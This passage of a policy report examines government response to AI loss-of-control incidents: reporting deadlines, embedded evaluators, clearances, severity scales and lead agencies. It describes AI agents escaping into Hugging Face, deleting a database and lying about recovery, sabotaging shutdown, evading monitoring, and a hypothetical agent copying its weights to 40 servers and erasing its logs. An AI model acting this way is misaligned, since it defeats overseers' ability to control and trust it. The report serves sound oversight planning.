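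Under the FRONTIER Act, the report would be due on day 6, because the 72 hours run from when the company has grounds for a reasonable belief. The AI Incident Reporting Act would allow until day 10. If "discovery" means the end of the internal review, Ortega's proposed 24-hour deadline would fall on day 13 and California's on day 27, assuming the escape counted there at all. Ortega's definition reduces the problem, since facts can weaken a safety claim before anyone has proved what happened. A company that accepted this on day 3 would have to report on day 4, but one that preferred to wait could still argue for waiting.

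The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) is ambiguous about when the 72-hour reporting period begins. It starts when a company determines that an incident has occurred "or" when it learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. A regulator would presumably enforce whichever came first, but a company's lawyer might argue that the company could count from either. The FRONTIER Act avoids this dispute by leaving out the determination.

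None of these deadlines starts when the incident occurs, so a company with poor monitoring may learn nothing for weeks and still report on time. Ortega does not settle how hard companies should have to look for incidents, for example by checking chat logs. Without some such requirement, the definition of discovery is of little use. The actual delays in 2026 suggest that this is a practical problem as well as a drafting one.

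Older industries have shorter deadlines for reporting incidents. According to Ortega, American nuclear plants must notify their regulator within one to 24 hours, depending on severity, and airlines must report accidents "immediately". Pennsylvania's governor announced a partial evacuation about 56 hours after the Three Mile Island accident. Under a 72-hour deadline, the plant could have filed its first official report after that announcement.

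### Incidents inside the laboratory

The most dangerous version of a model may be one the public has never used, but Ortega's proposal covers only models already in public deployment. He notes that companies could in principle write national security cases for internal use too. As written, his proposal would miss the unreleased model in the scenario by Wasil and colleagues.

California's law goes further by covering models still in training and requiring incident reports to state whether the event involved internal use. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are one of the few ways a government might learn of a dangerous model before an accident, but a company can choose another "reasonable schedule" by writing to the state. In New York, the office must agree to the schedule,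 and the FRONTIER Act would require federal consent.

Reporting rules need some kind of exception for testing. Companies deliberately provoke models into deceiving people or resisting shutdown, and a report on every successful provocation would be useless. The AI Incident Reporting Act excludes behavior that appears solely because an evaluation tried to produce it, if the model is not in production and the behavior does not suggest that the model would do the same in deployment. This seems about right. A model that hacks a practice target during a hacking test has done what the test required, but the exception should not apply if the model leaves the test environment and hacks somebody else's system.

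The same bill handles AI research less well. It would require a report if a model has shown "when unprompted" that it can greatly speed up AI development, and the developer believes this could have serious implications for security. But a company would normally tell its model to do research, as staff do in the Wasil scenario, so a literal reading of "unprompted" might exclude the acceleration that officials would most want to know about.

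### Objections and replies

Reporting duties could lead companies to flood the government with trivial reports. A rule covering every sign that a model had deceived its operator could include cases as minor as many of those in the CLTR observatory, and a developer with millions of users would have an enormous number of them. The AI Incident Reporting Act directs the Secretary of Commerce to limit ambiguity and unnecessary burdens, but it describes reportable behavior so broadly that this would be hard to do.

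California limits the number of reports mainly by requiring them only after someone is hurt, which also means they give little warning. Nuclear regulators accept more reports. Ortega describes a plant that in 2024 reported eight hours without a working secondary containment system, though there was no sign of a meltdown. Plants must also report when certain emergency systems switch on, even if they work perfectly. The near-miss clause in the AI Incident Reporting Act is narrower. It covers only dangers prevented by luck or some other outside circumstance, so it does not apply if the developer's own safeguards stopped the danger, though an attempted escape could still count under another heading. Reports of safeguards that barely worked are probably the most useful ones a government could receive about loss of control.

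As with voluntary cooperation, companies may fear that reporting will expose them to lawsuits and regulation. The AI Incident Reporting Act addresses this by keeping reports out of court cases against the developer and barring governments from using them to regulate the developer. The government could still act on a report to reduce a danger to the public, and plaintiffs could still sue using evidence obtained elsewhere.

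This protection conflicts with Ortega's regime, in which an incident report can lead directly to new binding security rules. A company will be more candid if its report cannot hurt it, but the public may reasonably expect a serious accident to change the rules. Aviation partly solves this problem by dividing the work between two agencies. As Ortega describes it, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but cannot regulate, and the Federal Aviation Administration issues any new requirements. Neither bill in Congress would divide the work this way for AI.

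Another objection is that the reports would be secret. California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public records laws, and the AI Incident Reporting Act would do the same at the federal level. There is good reason for this, since a detailed account of how a model escaped could help somebody repeat it. But outside researchers would have to rely on anonymized annual summaries, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, officials may have to remove most of the useful detail to hide a company's identity.

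The hardest objection to answer is that the agency receiving a report may not know what to do with it. In Ortega's example, government investigators query the model directly, work out which part of an input defeated its safeguards and write new tests for the whole industry. Few public bodies could do that, and he treats whether the agency would have the skills as outside the scope of his proposal. A state emergency office can take reports at night, but it would need help to tell a serious escape from a badly configured server. New York will charge large developers for the cost of running its office, which should at least pay for some specialists. Passing reports quickly to CAISI would be another solution, but neither state law requires it.

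### Employees who report without permission

A company can misread its own evidence or decide not to report it. Whistleblower laws give worried employees, like those in the Wasil scenario, a way to report their concerns and some protection afterwards.

California's law has the strongest whistleblower protections of the state and federal texts. It bars frontier developers from punishing covered employees who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. This protects employees who report a danger before anybody is hurt, when the company itself may have no duty to report. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal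 reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

The whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An ordinary researcher who notices that nobody understands the model's experiments may not be covered, although California's general whistleblower law still applies. The list of recipients for protected disclosures also omits the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the company's own reports.

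MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that New York dropped whistleblower protection from its final law, and the summary of the FRONTIER Act from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists none. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill much of that gap. It would protect employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Whistleblowers who faced retaliation could complain to the Labor Department, go to federal court if the department took more than 180 days, and win reinstatement with double back pay. Employment contracts could not waive these rights. The bill would not create the hotline with technically trained staff that Wasil and colleagues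 had proposed, so an employee with an urgent warning would still have to find the right official.

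## Government liaisons, clearances and classified briefings at AI companies

An employee who finds the right official may still be unable to share everything they know, and the official may know something the employee is not legally allowed to hear. For example, a company's research network might start sending data to an unknown server. The engineers know which model was running and suspect that it has escaped. An intelligence agency knows from its own sources that the server belongs to a foreign hacking group, which points to theft. The company would halt the model if it had escaped but look for an intruder if this was theft, so a wrong guess could waste the first few hours.

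Egan and colleagues likewise write that a handful of companies have most of the technical expertise but lack the national security knowledge and commercial incentives to manage risks to the country. They add that companies withhold details to protect trade secrets and avoid lawsuits, and that officials can be prosecuted for sharing classified information with people who lack a clearance.

### Officials inside the companies

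Wasil and colleagues propose that the government place auditors inside companies whose systems have major national security implications. The auditors would see privileged security information, attend staff meetings and interview employees. In the first hour of an emergency, they could ask the engineers whether an alarm was real and report the answer directly to the government, which would otherwise depend on what the company chose to tell it.

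The proposal draws on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's practice of stationing resident inspectors at power plants. Federal regulations give those inspectors the same immediate access as regular employees, and commercial reactors need a license from the commission to operate. AI developers need no such license. A willing company could host a liaison within weeks but could end the arrangement just as quickly. Compulsory access would probably require an act of Congress.

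The comparison with a reactor is also weak because a reactor stays in one place and has gauges that inspectors can check against written safety limits, while an AI model may run in several rented data centers and experts have not agreed on what measurements would show that it is unsafe. An official posted at a company's San Francisco office without access to the logs would learn little about what the model was doing. Staffing one such post around the clock takes about five people, so covering five companies would take about 25, all with skills that the companies also want.

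Bank supervision is a closer match because examiners work mainly from records and keep most of their findings confidential. But supervisors with access don't always act in time. The Federal Reserve had a dedicated team supervising Silicon Valley Bank, and the Fed's own review found that supervisors did not make the bank fix known weaknesses quickly enough. In March 2023, depositors withdrew more than $40 billion in a single day. An AI liaison would need to know when to raise the alarm, and someone in government would have to be ready to act on it.

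### Clearances, secure rooms and phone numbers

A security clearance is a government decision that a person may see classified information. Wasil and colleagues mention clearances for key staff as one possible requirement of a secure national AI laboratory. Under existing executive orders, an agency could also sponsor a few people at a private developer, but a top-secret clearance usually takes months. In 2004 Congress set a goal of deciding 90 percent of applications within an average of 60 days, but agencies have often missed it. Even 60 days is too long in an emergency that requires action within 48 hours. Agencies can grant temporary access in urgent cases, but clearing a company's security chief and a few senior engineers beforehand would be safer.

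Agencies could give cleared company staff regular classified briefings on foreign attempts to steal model weights, and call them in the same day if there was an incident. The briefings would have to take place in a room that meets government standards against eavesdropping. Building and certifying one at a company could take months, so in the meantime staff might have to drive to a federal office with one.

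Defense contractors have worked under such rules for decades. A company that makes parts for a secret aircraft needs cleared staff because the government controls the secret. At an AI company, most of the secrets officials need belong to the company and are not classified, so clearing its staff would not oblige it to share them. Clearances mainly help the government share information with the company. But a cleared security chief who learned who owned the server in the 2 a.m. example could not tell an uncleared engineer. Agencies can often get around this by writing an unclassified version that leaves out the source. In that example, an instruction to block the address and look for an intruder would probably be enough.

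Wasil and colleagues also want emergency plans to include simple flowcharts and contact details for people at AI companies, computing providers and national security agencies. They worry that a government staffer who receives an alarming report will not know whom to tell, or will tell a senior official who does not understand why it matters. A contact list solves only the first problem. However, these additions need no new legal power and could be ready within weeks. The list is still probably the most useful of these remedies for the effort involved, provided that somebody occasionally tests the numbers outside working hours.

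### What the testing agreements provide

CAISI and AISI already work with leading developers through voluntary testing agreements. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI had been evaluating the company's models for hacking, chemical and biological dangers for more than a year. In July 2025, CAISI and OpenAI also worked on the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user.

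CAISI got early access to learn how the product worked, and later attacked the released version. Its team found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because the product had other protections. The team then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, which tricks an agent into following an outsider's instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time, and could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computers the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites.

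The government testers got past several of OpenAI's protections. Product testing like this would be less help in an emergency, because it doesn't require the company to call CAISI when an unreleased model misbehaves. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, also told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results may reveal little about how a model behaves in other settings. Still, testers who had examined a model's predecessor would know some of the engineers and some of the weak points.

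### Evaluators already on site

Private evaluators have had closer access than these government tests provide, but on the companies' terms. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine how it monitors its agents, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers saw internal code and documentation and spoke to some technical staff. OpenAI had them escorted on site, and the devices it issued them stayed there.

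The two researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions unmonitored. These findings are strong evidence for giving outside researchers access. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes.

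The same two nonprofits investigated the July escape, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that a planned two-day visit grew to six days over three visits, and that the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only for the last visit. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. An official who first arrived during an emergency would face the same problem with less time.

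### The September pledges

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, promised to host "embedded evaluators", outside experts who would work inside their companies. Altman promised "employee-like access". According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic described similar access, including the chance to observe training and speak with staff. Later that month, executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a voluntary pledge to use an independent outside auditor or evaluator. The one-page accord does not explain how the reviews should work.

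In September Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but said it had not yet decided what evaluators could see or how they would report. OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, announces that the assessments are beginning, but UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo Research gave no start date. The clearest examples of evaluators working inside OpenAI therefore date from the summer, before the pledges.

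The terms differ considerably among the four. Quotations in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and criticism in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) show this.

| Assessor | Task | Access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Check whether models covertly work against their safeguards, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with selected unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems | OpenAI chooses which employees they may interview |
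| METR | Look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by reward | Intermediate versions of the model and monitoring records from that run | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests for unwanted behavior | Six weeks, with selected models, tests and results | No public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
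| Goodfire | Study the internal workings of models during training | "Deep access", without a precise definition | Findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

None of this gives assessors employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must tell OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. An employee who wanted to warn outsiders about the company's managers would be unlikely to use that route. thezvi adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which would be a basic task for a government inspector.

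OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that the company expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to people who are not on the list. The program still goes beyond what any law required of the company, and a team that spends four months inside should learn things that a test through an ordinary connection would miss.

### What evaluators may disclose

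Apollo Research will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency". This clearly improves on the summer pilot, in which the evaluators could not independently disclose redactions.

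Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. If Faculty counts as new, Anthropic could block its first report. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense for a software flaw, because publishing it early could help an attacker. In an emergency, however, evaluators should not have to wait for a publication process, so they would need permission, agreed beforehand, to phone CAISI or another agency at once.

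### Objections to closer contact

Officials who work with a company's staff every day may start to see problems as the company does, and some may hope for a job there. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long an inspector can stay at one plant for this reason. Private evaluators have a further incentive to be lenient, because the company can decline to invite them back. METR and Redwood stood by their findings on the Hugging Face incident, but acknowledged that fear of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators had affected their judgment calls when they drafted and redacted the report.

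Faculty's position is more awkward because Anthropic will pay for its work and has had a joint business group with Faculty's parent company, Accenture, since December 2025. An open letter from evaluators says that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. A government liaison's salary would come from public funds rather than from the AI company.

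Companies also worry that evaluators will take secrets to competitors. According to Reuters, the precautions under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. The second precaution would make shared problems harder to recognize, because someone who saw the same failure at two companies could warn that it was probably not one company's mistake. Liaisons at different companies could still make that comparison if they reported to the same government office, without sharing either company's code with the other.

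Clearance requirements would exclude many of the people who best understand a model. Executive Order 12968 generally restricts access to classified information to US citizens, with limited exceptions for foreigners with special expertise, and AI companies recruit worldwide. A company might also choose its emergency team by citizenship. Unclassified warnings avoid much of this problem, so agencies should probably use them whenever they can and reserve classified briefings for details that would expose a source.

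Secrecy could also keep a warning from the public. A company that shares bad news in a classified meeting might want it kept secret, and an agency might agree to protect its sources or avoid a panic. Officials and companies could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance on what they would tell the public in any serious incident, including whether it was still going on, which services it affected and what users should do.

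## Deciding when an incident is an emergency

Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for a loss of control and no consistent approach among companies. They recommend that developers write well-defined escalation protocols and rehearse them regularly.

Companies have their own escalation procedures. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* (2025), a comparison posted on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's plan was to send high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. At Google DeepMind, internal councils would review the response plan when a model reached an alert threshold. OpenAI had a Safety Advisory Group that reported to company leaders and a board committee. All of these groups are part of the company or oversee it, so a developer could follow its procedure fully without telling the government anything. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index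 Summer 2026* (2026) says that five developers have fuller frameworks, but that some still lack numerical thresholds and clear decision authority.

### Apollo's three grades

*The Loss of Control Playbook* proposes grades of loss of control, each with its own legal duties and responses, so that governments don't overreact to minor failures or under-prepare for serious ones. To work out the grades, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies. They found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 were detailed enough for them to estimate an economic cost.

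They compared the 12 by severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. This produced three grades:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. An example is a coding agent that deleted a company's database after users had told it to change nothing.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. In one scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure and resists removal while hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here.
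- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. The other four scenarios belong here.

Stix and colleagues do not count a deviation as loss of control. They put its upper limit at $1.4 billion in damage. They took this figure from a 2011 assessment by the Department of Homeland Security and adjusted it for inflation. In that assessment, the department treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost $1 billion or more, but the threshold for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure was $100 million. Damage to a power station caused by an AI system could therefore meet the department's threshold for a national-level event while Stix and colleagues would still class it as a deviation.

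A bigger weakness is that Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both severity and persistence. They converted each cost to a score with the formula 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴), which gives 62 for $1.4 billion and 100 for $550 trillion. Each scenario therefore gets the same score on both measures, and all 12 lie on one diagonal line. The method cannot represent a system that is very hard to stop but has not yet hurt anybody, which is the case an emergency official would most need to grade. Stix and colleagues concede that the two measures are not always equivalent and invite others to find a better method.

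### The Institute for Security and Technology's warning levels

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5 percent chance of the worst case should make loss of control a national security priority. They distinguish losing control *to* AI, when people gradually hand over decisions until they cannot take them back, from losing control *of* AI, when a system bypasses its safeguards. Only the second is likely to produce an event that somebody could report. Stix and colleagues similarly call loss of control a "creeping problem" whose start may be hard to identify.

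Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring of models after release, because they expect that one-time tests won't be enough for the next generation of models. They propose six warning levels, colored from white to black, and cite precedents including Britain's terrorism threat levels and the American military's DEFCON system. They take no position on which level applies now.

The database deletion shows how hard the levels are to apply to a single case. After wiping the data, the agent created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the originals. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call the incident isolated and quickly contained, which fits Level 2. But they also find deception and rudimentary self-preservation in it, and the Level 4 criteria include concealment and measurable harm. The full table joins many of its criteria with "and/or",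 so either rating is defensible.

One problem is that the lower levels measure how widespread a behavior is across the industry, as a terrorism threat level describes a whole country. But an official dealing with one escaped agent needs to know how dangerous that agent is. CISA (2023) published advice on national cyber alerts that cited an earlier lesson from homeland security, that a national alert is too vague to act on if it names no group or region. A "Level 3, Orange" alert for AI would probably have the same problem unless it named the model and included instructions.

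### Cyber severity scales

American agencies already rate cyber incidents from 0 to 5. Under CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan*, an incident at Level 3 or above is "significant", and the government may form a special group to coordinate the response. Cyber Defense Magazine's *Cyber Warnings* quotes the definition of a significant incident as one "likely to result in demonstrable harm" to national security, the economy, public health and similar interests. Officials can therefore act before harm occurs if they can show it is likely. An annex to the *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* also ties the rating to the urgency of the response, the seniority of its coordinators and the resources it needs, which neither set of AI grades does.

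When a federal agency reports an incident, CISA promises a risk rating within an hour, according to its *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* (2023). Analysts score the incident on eight attributes listed in the guidelines, including its effect on services and information, how recoverable the damage is, where the activity took place and who was behind it. They then combine the scores into a weighted average between 0 and 100, as the OSCE, a European security organization, explains.

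The attributes are better suited to scoring an intruder than a company's own AI agent. An agent with valid credentials could give its overseers misleading advice for months without breaking into a network, stealing a file or interrupting a service. It would score low on most attributes, and the "actor" would be a product the company itself had installed. The White House's *United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), the directive behind the scale, mentions malfunction and human error alongside malicious activity. Federal policy could therefore cover a runaway agent, but the scoring would probably understate the danger.

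Countries must notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to AI. Its framework calls for immediate escalation, even before anyone confirms harm, if a developer loses control of a model, if somebody or something copies out the model's weights, or if the model helps with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. An escalated incident needs international coordination, while a lesser "alert" calls for information sharing or technical support.

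In a test of the framework on ten incidents, five were escalated, two led to alerts and three were discarded. The only incident in the loss-of-control category, which involved strategic misalignment by an autonomous agent, led only to an alert. Even an automatic trigger evidently depends on what officials are willing to call a loss of control.

### Forty copies and no damage

Suppose an agent at a frontier AI company has been running research jobs over a weekend. On Monday morning, engineers find that it has copied itself, including its weights, to 40 servers rented from outside cloud providers. It paid through a company account that it had permission to use, so it did not break into anything. It also deleted the records of the transfers from its activity log. The copies are running and have added $60,000 to the company's bill, but they have done no other damage.

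| Scale | Likely rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stix and colleagues | Deviation | $60,000 scores about 32, far below the 62 for a national-level event |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Level 1, 2 or 4 | It is a single case from a research network, but the agent hid what it did |
| US cyber scale | Probably below Level 3 | There was no breach, and officials cannot yet show that harm is likely |
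| Gomez and colleagues | Escalate at once | The weights have left the developer's control |

An official using the cyber scale would probably leave the problem to the company, while one using the framework by Gomez and colleagues would call other governments. Apollo's method supports two classifications. The incident's cost makes it a deviation, but deviations are supposed to be relatively easy to contain, and 40 copies at several providers may not be.

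If the agent had instead hacked into 40 hospital servers, the cyber rating would rise because there would be a breach and 40 victims, even though the copies might be no harder to find or stop. The cyber scale is useful for protecting the hospitals, but it does little to help officials judge whether anyone still controls the AI.

The most important question in this case is whether there are only 40 copies. If the engineers have a complete list, the providers can wipe the machines that afternoon and end the incident. If the agent deleted some entries that nobody has recovered, another copy could still be making more. The figure accompanying the warning levels includes a line beyond which nobody can restore a system to a safe state without destructive measures. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) similarly separates cases where regaining control is extremely costly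 from those where it is impossible. A practical emergency scale should probably be based first on whether control can be regained, and only second on the damage so far.

### Acting on behavior or waiting for damage

A trigger based on behavior would take effect on Monday morning, while one based on damage would not take effect until a copy attacked something, which might be too late. If every copy made another every six hours, 40 would become 640 after a day and about 164,000 after three. Real growth would be slower because each copy needs expensive hardware, but the example shows how a few days' delay could make the problem much larger. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that by Level 4 the systems may already be in use at scale, and that at the most critical levels there may be too little time between detection and intervention to contain them.

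Most reporting triggers in the EU's AI Act, like California's, require harm. Gomez and colleagues say escalating earlier is justified when three conditions hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the risk and its results. The 40 copies meet the first condition and probably the last, since the developer saw the copying but only the cloud providers can see what the copies are doing. Whether severe harm is likely is much less clear, and the company's lawyers would presumably focus on that condition.

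Waiting for damage before declaring an emergency has advantages, because damage is easier to prove than an AI system's intentions and officials have less room to shut down a company they merely dislike. Triggers based on an AI system's behavior would also go off often. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. In follow-up tests, clearer instructions reduced the sabotage in some models without ending it. Under a rule that treated any resistance to shutdown as an emergency, the government would have declared one over a laboratory test. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life, and no government can stay in a permanent state of emergency.

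To illustrate the trade-off with invented figures, suppose a full emergency response costs $50 million in lost business, and acting early would prevent a $1.4 billion loss if the danger were real. Acting early is then worthwhile whenever the chance of real danger is above 50 ÷ 1,400, or about 3.6 percent. But if officials acted every time the chance was 3.6 percent, they would have about 27 false alarms for each real emergency. Companies and ministers would stop taking the alarms seriously long before the twenty-seventh.

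Governments should make the early response cheaper. If sending two engineers to inspect the logs cost $500,000 and prevented the same loss, it would be worth doing at odds of about one in 2,800. An agent's behavior should therefore trigger steps that are quick and easy to undo, such as preserving the logs, freezing the agent's accounts and asking the cloud providers to look for more copies. Officials should need stronger evidence before interrupting services people depend on, but they should not have to wait for an injury if the engineers say they cannot find every copy.

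European financial rules could serve as a model for a threshold between these extremes. Gomez and colleagues describe reporting criteria for computer failures at financial firms that include more than 100,000 affected clients, a failure lasting over 24 hours and effects in at least two EU countries. For a runaway agent, the equivalents might be the number of copies unaccounted for, the hours since staff last had control and the number of providers or countries involved. An official could check those numbers during an incident without deciding whether the agent was scheming.

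*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) proposes preparing even earlier, by planning thresholds, safety measures and tests for dangerous capabilities in advance. If a test showed that a model could copy itself, officials could check the contact list and put specialists on call. That test result would be a poor reason to declare an emergency, because a model that can escape may never try.

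### When the developer disputes the facts

On Monday afternoon, the company tells officials that an employee authorized a backup test and that the agent was following instructions. If this is true, there is no emergency. The company has the logs and the engineers, so it is probably the only party that can check this quickly. But it also has the most to lose from an emergency declaration, so it should not have the final say.

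Under the American cyber plan, three federal centers jointly assess an incident's severity. They may ask private companies for their views, but the government decides the rating. This division of roles is sensible, although the centers specialize in cybersecurity rather than AI. The plan also assumes that officials will often learn of an incident because the affected company volunteers the information, but a company that disputes that there is an emergency may share little.

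Britain has a clearer rule for cyber incidents. Under the National Cyber Security Centre's *Categorising UK cyber incidents*, only the Centre and law enforcement can assign a category on its six-level scale, so a company can report an incident but cannot downgrade it. For AI, CAISI or AISI could establish the technical facts, and a senior official named in advance could make the decision. Giving either body both jobs would be risky, since they rely on developers for voluntary access and might hesitate to overrule them.

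The rules also need to cover missing evidence. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that decision-makers should define in advance which risks they will accept and what emergency powers they will use once those limits are passed. They could also set a deadline for the company to hand over the logs, perhaps six hours. If the company missed it, officials would provisionally assume that the agent had acted on its own, but only to justify steps that cause little disruption and can be reversed. Harsher measures would need a written finding that a court could review later. The AI Kill Switch Act sets statutory triggers for a halt, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has called for objective findings.

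Officials need not rely entirely on what the developer tells them. The cloud providers' records would show when the 40 servers started, which account paid for them and whether that account had rented any others. Those records might not prove who gave the order.

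## Lead agencies, playbooks, information sharing and exercises

The United States has no published plan for who would lead the response to a loss of control over AI. Officials would probably fall back on the 2016 presidential directive on cyber incidents, which divides the work among agencies by type of task.

Under the directive, the FBI leads the investigation, the Department of Homeland Security (in practice CISA) helps victims protect their systems, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence pulls together the intelligence. The victim manages its own operations, usually without government involvement if it is a private company. This works well enough for a hacked hospital, but a frontier developer whose own agent has escaped is both the victim and the owner of the system causing the incident, so the usual rule would leave it with the most important decisions.

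### The likely division of work

| Body | Job it would probably take | Difficulty with the 40 copies |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Council | Call the agencies together and take disputed choices to the president | It coordinates other agencies and has no engineers to send |
| CISA | Warn and help the owners of threatened networks | It can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies, but not to an AI developer |
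| FBI | Collect evidence and look for a culprit | There may be no crime and no suspect |
| CAISI | Explain what the model can do and how it behaved in tests | Its access depends on voluntary agreements |
| Pentagon, including the National Security Agency | Defend military networks and act against servers abroad | It has a limited role on civilian networks at home |
| Energy Department | Help keep the power grid running and lend its weapons scientists | Its expertise may not be relevant unless the agent threatens the grid or has weapons knowledge |

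None of these bodies is responsible for confirming that every copy is gone. The directive also doesn't assign anyone to ask several competing cloud providers to search their machines, although that would be the most urgent task in this case.

Egan and colleagues propose making CAISI the lead agency on AI risks and creating a working group on AI and national security, led jointly by the National Security Council and the White House science office. Outside emergencies, the two proposals are compatible, because CAISI could supply evidence and the group could settle policy. It is less clear who would chair the first call in an emergency. CAISI knows the models but is small, so a senior National Security Council official should probably chair, with CAISI giving technical advice.

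CISA would normally be the obvious agency to deal with the owners of power plants and hospitals, but Cybersecurity Dive reported in June 2026 that more than a thousand CISA staff had left, including many key experts in areas such as AI security. CISA's Nick Andersen insisted the agency was ready to play a leading role, but people familiar with the response to Mythos disagreed. According to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), Andersen joined early White House calls with technology companies, but one source said he had little influence on the process.

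In October 2026 the president announced a Super Intelligence Force to "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with AI firms and infrastructure organizations (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). A month later, Geller (2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*) found that CISA was still missing from public discussion of the group. Experts warned that without CISA the group could have trouble working with infrastructure operators.

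The FBI has a clearer job, but mainly when there is an attacker. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) describes the FBI's six-step Countershift approach, which is meant to help organizations prepare for intrusions, respond faster and report them to people who can act at once. An engineer could use the same reporting route for an escaped agent. But the agent in this case paid for its servers through an authorized account, so an FBI duty officer might reasonably ask what crime to investigate.

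### What a playbook contains

A playbook is a set of written steps for one type of crisis, short enough to use during the crisis. It can save people from spending the first hour working out whom to phone, but it cannot create legal powers.

A useful playbook for the 40 copies might start by naming the official in charge, a deputy who can take over at night, and a technical adviser. It would then list phone numbers for the developer, the large cloud providers and the agencies. Next, it would set out decision points, each linking a fact to an action. For example, if the developer could not account for every copy within six hours, the official in charge would ask all the large cloud providers to search for the model's files.

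The playbook would also contain draft requests and orders that government lawyers had already checked, with blanks for the model's name and the date. Without these drafts, a lawyer might have to write the documents from scratch in the middle of the night. The last part would be a public statement that an official could complete within minutes. Speed matters here because employees or customers may already be posting about the escape.

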